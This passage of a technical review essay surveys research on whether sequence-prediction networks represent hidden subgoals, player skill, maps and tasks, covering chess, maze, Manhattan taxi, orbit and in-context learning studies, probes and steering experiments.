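A controller trained with labels might impose the researchers' own division of the task on the network. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also trained a second network, called a metacontroller, to produce controllers without any labels. It reads the frozen network's residual stream, and its training rewards better predictions of the next action while penalizing the amount of information it passes on. At each step it proposes a new code $\tilde z_t$, which it mixes with the previous one:

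$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

A small network then converts $z_t$ into a controller. When the switch $\beta_t$ is near 0, the old controller stays in place, and when it is near 1, a new one replaces it. Training did not require the switch to stay still for long periods, but it did, and it jumped almost exactly when the agent changed subgoal.

During training, the metacontroller has access to the whole sequence, including future steps, because an agent heading for red may take the same first steps as one heading for green. With this access, the metacontroller could in principle have found the subgoals without help from the pretrained network. To check this, the researchers trained the two together instead of freezing the pretrained network. For most settings of the information penalty, the switch then jumped only once, at the very start. The division into subgoals thus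 appears to depend on what the network had learned from prediction alone.

The researchers also measured what individual codes do in the robot experiment. They generated runs with randomly sampled codes, noted which code was active when the robot reached each colour, and reused that code in other layouts. Switching on a code partway through a run raised the rate of reaching its colour from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never follow each other in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

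These gains are modest, and at least about two-thirds of the attempts still failed. The crude way of collecting codes may explain some of the failures, since a random code that happened to be active when the robot reached blue need not mean "go to blue". Still, a code found without labels had a similar effect in a new place, at a new time and in a new order, which a memorized sequence of movements would not have had.

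### How far the result reaches

When the weight on the observation loss, $\lambda$, was very low, some networks completely failed to learn subgoals that the controllers could use. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is specific to their grid world. A language model's loss normally counts every token equally, so failures at very low $\lambda$ are only weak evidence against ordinary next-token training. But the main experiments also used unequal weights, with $\lambda$ set to 0 or 0.01 on the grid and to 10 for the robot.

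The data came from experts. On the grid, a program calculated the shortest routes, and for the robot, the researchers first trained an agent with rewards. People pursue their goals much less consistently than these experts do. When the researchers added random moves to the grid data, the network still learned usable subgoals, but the metacontroller found them less well as the demonstrations became noisier.

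The biggest limitation may be that there were only four subgoals, all of which appeared throughout training. The network could learn them as four fixed categories and never had to infer an unfamiliar goal. The tests put familiar subgoals in a new order, which is much easier to handle than a goal the network has never encountered. Even so, the controllers worked in new layouts and orders, which makes this a clear case of next-token training producing an internal mechanism organized around hidden goals.

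### Chess players of different strength

A chess player's skill is another hidden cause of their moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the transformers learned to predict the next character. They received no board, rules or player ratings.

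The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen also deleted a piece from the network's internal representation of the board while leaving the written game unchanged. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The findings from random Othello games therefore extend to games that people played to win.

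Elo ratings measure a chess player's skill by their results. In the middle of a game, a probe could distinguish players with the white pieces rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Estimating exact ratings was harder. The probe was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for the untrained network. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate wouldn't be far off.

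To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the averages is a "skill vector", which he added to or subtracted from the activations as the network played against the chess program Stockfish on its weakest setting. Some games began from the standard position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

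| Network and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector had a large effect, but this is weak evidence on its own, because damaging a chess network almost always makes it play worse. The damage wasn't indiscriminate, since over 98% of the moves were still legal. Adding the vector after a random start is more informative, because random damage is very unlikely to raise a win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size, which would have been useful.

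He attributes the difference between the two kinds of start to the fact that 20 random moves look like the work of bad players, so the network predicts more bad moves. The skill probe supports this, because it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. If he is right, the added vector corrects the network's mistaken estimate of the players' skill, and there was less to correct in games with a standard start.

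The vector may represent the quality of the moves so far rather than the player's skill. This is the same ambiguity as between the running count and the door in the corridor, and distinguishing the two would probably do little to help the network predict human games. Either way, the network has extracted something from the moves that the text never states, and it uses this to predict how well the players will continue to play.

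A network's win rate also depends on how researchers pick moves from its probabilities. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in its training data when they sampled at low temperature, which favours the most probable moves. So strong play by itself isn't evidence that a network is predicting a strong player's moves.

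### What happens when the rating is given

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a network that treats a player as weak loses the information needed to find a good move or only stops using it. The experiment used Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves. Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can infer skill, but the researchers could change the rating while keeping the position the same.

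The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into moves. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. Strengthening internal features related to the relevant concepts, instead of retraining, raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when random features were strengthened.

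Maia-2 evidently retains most of the information required to predict the strong move even when it predicts the weak one. If the same is true of the networks trained only on game records, it would explain how a single vector could restore so much of their strength after a random start.

A later network, Maia-3, also receives the rating as input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how the network represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of two learned vectors:

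$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

In Maia-3, for example, a player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one. This linear interpolation is part of the model's design, but Karvonen found a direction with a similar function in networks that had never been given players' ratings.

### Mazes with a marked target

Networks that solve mazes receive their goal in the input. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) wrote each maze as a list of connections between squares, followed by the start and the target, and their networks had to predict the shortest path that came next. In the larger network, linear probes could reconstruct most of the walls from the vector at a single token, the marker that introduces the path.

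In the smaller network, one attention head consistently attended to the marker that follows the target's coordinates. The researchers suggest that a later head uses this to look up the target, but they did not test this by intervening. Such a mechanism would copy the goal from the input. The taxi-route networks with an internal "goal compass" also have their destination in the input.

Reaching the target is also a poor measure of whether a network has solved the maze, because the prompt states the target and a network can end its path there without finding a valid route. The smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5% of mazes with forks, but only 37.5% of its paths avoided crossing walls. The larger network, which had trained on mazes with forks, reached the target 99.2% of the time, and 84.0% of its paths avoided crossing walls.

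*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that such networks use an internal map. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a small number of active features, and found that some features corresponded to individual connections in the maze. Switching such a feature on or off could make the network choose a path as though the maze had changed, although switching features on worked better than switching them off.

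### When the network produces the actions itself

A network that infers hidden causes from actions can infer them wrongly when it generates the actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. In the records of the expert's choices, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A network trained on these records correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

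When the network has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize will be inside, although the true probability is one half, because it treats its own guess as an expert's choice.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The two formulas below give the correct update after an expert's action and after the network's own:

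$$p(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$p(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the action was chosen without knowledge of $\theta$. Only the result of such an action gives evidence about $\theta$, so the factor $p(a\mid\theta)$ disappears. Ordinary next-token prediction uses the first formula for everything in its context, regardless of who produced it.

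The error can persist through a long series of bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model of this expert picks arm 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 rather than arm 1 is best to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss. In one simulated run, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times, and never tried the best arm. When the model used the second formula, it settled mainly on the best arm in all three runs shown in the paper.

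In the corridor example, the agent chooses its door freely. If a network generating such a walk takes an accidental step to the right as evidence for the right-hand door, it will tend to keep going right, much as an agent with that goal would. This does no harm because neither door is the correct one. The same kind of inference causes errors when the expert's actions depended on a fact that the network can't observe. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, and then continues as though this were established.

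A network can make a similar error about an agent's skill. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A player who will keep picking diamonds should therefore open with one. But if the players in the training data choose at random, two-thirds of their winning games begin with a heart. A network trained on these games and asked to produce a winning one will usually open with a heart, which would be the better choice if its later moves were random.

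More records of the same kind don't solve the problem. If the network's action differs from the expert's, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the network's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. Ortega and colleagues propose training with an expert who reveals the action they would have taken at each step. Douglas and colleagues instead retrained a small transformer on the results of its own actions. Its task was to open a padlock with 15 switches. It could learn the correct settings for only ten of them from the expert records, because the other five changed every time. Before retraining, the network tended to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches. Retraining reduced the gap between its predictions and the true results from 1.39 to 0.18, but the network opened the lock only slightly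 more often, in 17.1% of attempts instead of 16.3%.

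## Tests of coherence: the Manhattan taxi model and other stress tests

A representation that works well on familiar sequences can fail on unusual ones. Researchers have therefore made networks continue unusual sequences or apply what they learned to a new task. The most instructive case is a network trained on taxi rides, because two groups studied it and reached very different conclusions about its map of the city.

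### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way or two-way streets. They wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N NW E", followed by an end marker, and trained transformers to predict the next token. The text states the goal of each ride, its destination, but never gives the location of an intersection or the streets that leave it.

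The researchers trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks generated for new pairs of intersections were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network produce routes between 6,400 randomly chosen pairs of intersections. They then drew a map on which all those routes would be possible, adding a street only when a route required one that doesn't exist. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and altered turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not simply random.

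They also introduced detours. At each step, with 75% probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, while ensuring that the taxi could still reach its destination. The random-walk network still completed a valid route 51% of the time. But detours at only 1% of steps cut the shortest-path network's valid routes from 99% to 66%, and at 50% of steps it completed none.

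### Compression and distinction

A network can predict legal moves while representing little of the game's state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that gives each column a probability of one seventh, whatever the position, will predict a legal move more than 99% of the time. Differences between positions don't affect which moves are legal until a column fills up, perhaps hundreds of moves later.

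They therefore designed two measures that test predictions further ahead. Suppose a taxi can reach the same corner by going north and then east, or east and then north. If its destination is the same, the same continuations are legal after both routes. The compression metric tests whether the network's predictions reflect this. It samples continuations after one route and checks that every token in them also has a probability above 1% after the other. If "south, east" passes after one route but fails after the other, the network's predictions differ as if the routes led to different corners.

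The distinction metric looks for the opposite error. Suppose two different corners both allow a turn east, but only from the first can the taxi then turn north. The next turn doesn't separate the two corners, but the continuation "east, north" does. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal from the first corner and not from the second, and let $B$ contain the ones in $D$ that become illegal from the second corner only at their last step. Let $\hat D$ and $\hat B$ be the corresponding sets according to the network's predictions. Then

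$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap\hat D|}{|B|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|\hat B\cap D|}{|\hat B|}$$

Recall is low if the network misses real differences between the corners, and precision is low if its predictions contain differences that don't exist. The compression metric is precision computed for two routes to the same corner. In that case $D$ is empty, so the pair scores 1 if $\hat B$ is also empty and 0 otherwise.

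| Network | Legal top prediction | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguishes different corners almost perfectly but fails half the compression tests. A network that makes very few mistakes could still score 0.50, because the test is very strict. It samples 30 continuations for each pair, and a pair fails if any continuation contains even one token below the probability threshold. If each continuation has 50 tokens, and each token independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below the threshold, a pair passes only 47% of the time.

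Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The one trained on random games did well on both metrics, and the one trained on championship games did poorly. Random play and random walks include many more unusual situations than skilled play does, which probably leads a network to learn the rules more fully. This is a problem for the search for hidden goals, because networks seem to learn the surrounding world less well from purposeful data.

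### The map inside the network

The metrics use only the network's outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection, they averaged the residual-stream activations over many rides through it and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave them one direction per intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they picked the intersection with the closest average. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

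They then tested whether the network uses these directions. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. After a ride had brought the taxi to $X$, they changed the activation at layer 11:

$$h\leftarrow h+1.5\,u_T-1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_X$ and $u_T$ are the directions for the two intersections. After the edit, the network chose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used the directions for random intersections instead.

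A network could pass this test by storing a list of positions and the moves available at each, without any record of where the streets lead. To look for that record, Beckmann and colleagues injected the direction for one intersection, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained linear probes to predict which intersection each possible move would lead to. At intersections they had not been trained on, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

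The network also keeps a running record of its position. When the researchers erased position information from the earlier steps of a long ride, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the earlier moves instead left it at 99.0%. So the network mostly updates its recent positions, as an observer updates a belief state, rather than recomputing its position from the origin and all the moves.

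### A compass pointing to the destination

Most intersections offer several legal moves, so a map alone is not enough to reach a destination. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network selects among these moves with the help of what they call a goal compass, which encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination.

To find it, they sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by bearing. Let $m_k$ be the average activation of group $k$, after centring, and $\alpha_k$ the bearing in the middle of that group. Weighting the averages by the cosines of the bearings gives one axis, and weighting them by the sines gives the other:

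$$p=\sum_k m_k\cos\alpha_k,\qquad q=\sum_k m_k\sin\alpha_k$$

These axes span a plane in which the activation's angle gives the bearing. On new rides, the bearing read from this angle had a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set the angle to a bearing they chose for 12 moves, the taxi travelled in roughly that direction, again with a median error of 18.1°.

They then removed the plane from the activations and had the network generate complete rides. The table shows how many reached the destination.

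| Moves from start to destination | With compass | Without compass | Without a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7 to 11 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12 to 17 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18 to 32 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, at least 99.5% of the moves were still legal at every distance, but the taxi wandered. This effect is much more specific than general damage to the network would produce, and it shows that a component for pursuing a destination can be largely separate from one for following the rules.

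The compass bearing depends on both the taxi's current position and its destination, and it appears nowhere in the text, so the network can't simply copy it from the input. But the input does include the destination, so the network doesn't have to infer where the taxi is going.

The training data also complicate the word "goal". The rides are random walks, so the destination at the start of each one appears to be the place where the walk ended, not somewhere a driver was trying to reach. The destination still helps to predict the moves, because a walk that ends in the north is somewhat more likely to step north. That correlation is enough for a network to learn to represent the direction of the destination and steer toward it, even though no purpose produced the data, as with the second agent in the corridor, who had no door in mind.

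The network's own routes reflect this origin. On average, they were 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Beckmann and colleagues cut this to 1.26 by changing the network's activations along a single direction, which they found by comparing rides that stop at their destination with rides that pass through it and continue. The edited routes looked far more purposeful, although slightly fewer of them ended at the destination (89% instead of 95%).

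Networks trained on shortest paths do head straight for the destination, and they also have a compass that can steer them. Their maps look much worse, though. Only 12.7% of intersections were reliably readable by the method of closest averages in the network trained on exact shortest paths. The information may be present in a form that the averages don't capture, since the trained probe in the original study read the current intersection from the shortest-path network with 91% accuracy. Even so, this network completed none of the rides in Beckmann and colleagues' detour test, so a working compass evidently doesn't require a map good enough for unfamiliar routes.

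### How overlapping directions cause illegal moves

The random-walk network drives through buildings even if its map is accurate. Beckmann and colleagues trace the problem to how it stores intersections. Most of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1°.

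Suppose the activation consists of a signal of strength $w$ along the true intersection's direction $u_T$, plus noise $n$ perpendicular to it. Along a wrong direction $u_W$, at an angle $\theta$ to the true one, the reading is

$$w\cos\theta+n\cdot u_W$$

The wrong intersection has the higher reading if

$$n\cdot u_W>w\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

At 48.1°, this takes noise of about 133 along the wrong direction if the signal strength is 400, and about 57 if it is 171. With thousands of wrong directions, the noise has a good chance of being unusually large along at least one of them.

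Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, its next move is probably legal anyway, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake. Illegal moves become likely when the signal is so weak that the network mistakes the intersection for a less similar one, or when several wrong intersections together support a move.

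This happens mainly in situations the network hardly ever saw in training. The pairs used to reconstruct the map were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for training rides. Sometimes the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such moments make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these test rides, but they account for 57% of the rides that leave the map. The signal for the taxi's true position is much weaker at these moments. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise among the position directions, the probability of illegal moves fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

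Repeated detours push the taxi into the same kind of situation, because the move the network ranks lowest nearly always leads away from the destination. The compression test does too, though less obviously. Beckmann and colleagues examined the network's internal representations for 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair both routes led to the representation of the same, correct intersection. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test because the network went wrong later, on the way to the destination.

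They confirmed this by keeping 60 pairs of routes fixed and moving only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, while the rate of illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The score is meant to compare two ways of arriving at a corner, but it depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the journey is.

Finally, they added the correct intersection's vector to the activations after every move:

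| Test | Unchanged | Correct position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The reply shows that the network contains and uses an accurate map, and that the jumble drawn from its outputs is not a picture of that map. The network is still not a good navigator, since 28% of the detour rides failed even with constant help from researchers who knew the taxi's true position. Vafa and colleagues defined recovery of a world model by the sequences a network can generate rather than by its activations, a definition that someone who wanted directions would have good reason to prefer. The network still doesn't meet it.

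A network can also navigate better without having a better map. A narrower network trained on the same random walks had similar map scores and succeeded in 77.5% of detour rides. Adding next-latent prediction raised its success rate only to 78.5%.

### Planetary orbits

A network might also learn the right structure for one task but be unable to apply it to another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as the coordinates of each body at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Newton's laws generate these orbits from the bodies' positions, velocities and masses, so the researchers asked whether the network relied on the same quantities.

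Their inductive-bias probe measures how a network generalizes from a few examples. In a simpler world, an agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on 100 labelled examples, and see how it labels other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. If the network organizes sequences by position, it should give the two sequences above the same label every time.

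With $\phi(x)$ for the true state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label the network gives after training on examples $D$, the two scores are

$$\text{respecting state}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

The scores are rescaled so that 0 means no better than an uninformative network and 1 means perfect. On the line of five positions, a transformer trained on next-token prediction scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. On Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

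By this measure, learning to predict Othello moves did nothing to make the transformer generalize by board position. But when Vafa and colleagues trained networks on many more examples to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. Pretraining had clearly taught the network something useful about the board. The probe tests whether the network relies on the board by default when it has only a few examples with arbitrary labels, which is much more demanding than having a representation of the board.

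The transformer also tended to give similar labels to different Othello boards with the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 at distinguishing them, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the network keeps only enough of the board to predict which moves are legal. But the taxi network also groups intersections by legal moves, and it can still distinguish nearly all of them.

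The orbit network did badly on a version of the probe for continuous quantities, so the researchers tried a more direct test. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of this force on 9,000 two-body systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of test systems gave five different formulas. One of them was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even contain the distance. A basic method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law from all five, so the examples contained enough information.

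### Two replies about Newton's law

The first reply is that the fine-tuning was at fault. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of systems outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates and 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network.

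Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representations of speed and distance. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the poor results on our solar system, but it explains the five formulas less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on stars of varying mass.

The evidence from the frozen network is also incomplete. The probe's forces were off by 24.5% on average, and the formula that best described them contained $1/r^2$ plus a leftover term. The researchers did not change the supposed force representation to see whether the predicted orbit would change. Both groups could well be right, since a network can contain information about a force without using it when it learns a new task.

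In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Even after 20 billion tokens, the best linear fit from the token vectors to the coordinates had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without a good estimate of position, the network can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

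Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to keep errors from building up. What the transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could access. With 100, probes could read the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes could read the force better than the shape, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force.

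A short calculation explains the second result. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $\vec a_t$ the acceleration, then for small steps

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The network already has the two positions, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a long record, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The ellipse gave better predictions because fitting many points averages out the noise.

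The network with the longer record had found a correct description of its data, though one less general than Newton's. Like the running count in the corridor, this description was enough to predict well. These transformers also predicted continuous numbers under a squared-error loss, so their success shows what a network can learn from prediction under favourable conditions, but not what the original network learned from ordinary next-token training.

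### Patterns that a model finds in its prompt

The taxi and orbit networks each learned one world over millions of examples, but a language model often has to pick up a structure, or a person's goal, from a single prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use what they pick up this way.

They placed 16 or 25 unrelated common words at random on a hidden grid, or along a line. For the grids, the prompt contained a random walk from word to word, and for the lines it contained pairs of neighbouring words. The models never received the layout. The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and measured how well the models' activations reflected the grid with

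$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbouring words and 0 for others. A low value means that neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. The value generally fell as the walk went on, which confirms an earlier finding that models can form such a map from the prompt alone.

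The models could use the map to continue the walk, reliably choosing a neighbouring word, when the walk was already part of their own answer. They struggled when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The activations reflected the grid at least as well in that case, so a worse map can't explain the difference.

A second task required the models to apply the layout to something new. After the walk, the prompt gave six to ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it, and then a new word to replace. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, this is not much better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the words that had appeared next to the given word. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word,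 some models scored above 75%, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a probe can read it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. As evidence of inertness, they report that the words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. This evidence is indirect because they did not intervene on the representation of the grid to see whether the answers changed. But it is a good reason to be cautious about probes for hidden goals in language models, since a model may form a usable representation while reading someone's behaviour and have little access to it when a later question requires it.

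Models that write out their reasoning did better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on the grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. All of these models had post-training, so their scores can't isolate the effect of next-token prediction. They also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer models.

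## Tasks and plans inside large pretrained language models

Nobody has a complete list of the rules and goals behind the text that large language models learn from, so researchers can't compare a model's activations with a known process that generated the text, as they can for models trained on Othello games or taxi rides. They can still control what a prompt leaves out. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that give worked examples without naming the task, and from openings that call for a particular word later in the text.

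### Tasks hidden in examples

A good base model will usually continue the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" with "late", even though the prompt never mentions opposites. The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats this as inferring a hidden task, but it describes only the model's outputs. In 2023, two groups looked for a representation of the task in the activations.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model several examples followed by an arbitrary query word and an arrow. They saved the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ at that last arrow, after an intermediate layer $\ell$. They then gave the model only a new word and an arrow, such as "big →", and overwrote the vector at the arrow:

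$$h_\ell(\text{big}\rightarrow)\;\leftarrow\;h_\ell(\text{examples, query}\rightarrow)$$

The new prompt contains no examples, so if the model answers "small", the saved vector must have supplied the task of giving an opposite. On a range of simple tasks, such as translating words or naming capitals, the models kept most of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, assembled a similar vector from attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted each average into prompts with shuffled answers, which give no usable evidence of the task, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum over the set $A$ of heads with the largest effects:

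$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in A}\bar a^{(t)}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a^{(t)}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream made models perform the task without examples, even in the middle of ordinary sentences quite unlike the original prompts.

Both groups worked with base models, including GPT-J, so post-training cannot explain the result. This result is the best evidence from large models that next-token training produces a usable representation of something the text does not state. But what is represented is a rule for turning one word into another, which is much simpler than a person's reason for writing.

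Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model from Anthropic. When a prompt in English, French or Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", the same group of antonym features became active in the middle layers. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. They had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. Because the prompts state the task, the result shows more about how a model carries out a task than about how it infers one.

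Later work suggests that task vectors depend on the details of training. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, in transformers trained on linear regression problems, such vectors form most readily at moderate depth, when each input is close to its output in the prompt, and are clearest before the loss levels off. The paper also adds a second loss that encourages a task vector to form at a chosen place, which improved accuracy and robustness. Like the belief-state objectives, this second loss goes beyond next-token prediction.

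*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, and so works like a single blended example. A simplified network shows why this would be limiting. Suppose that the network answers a query $x$ by comparing it with each example input $x_i$ and adding up the outputs $y_i$ in proportion:

$$\hat y=\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

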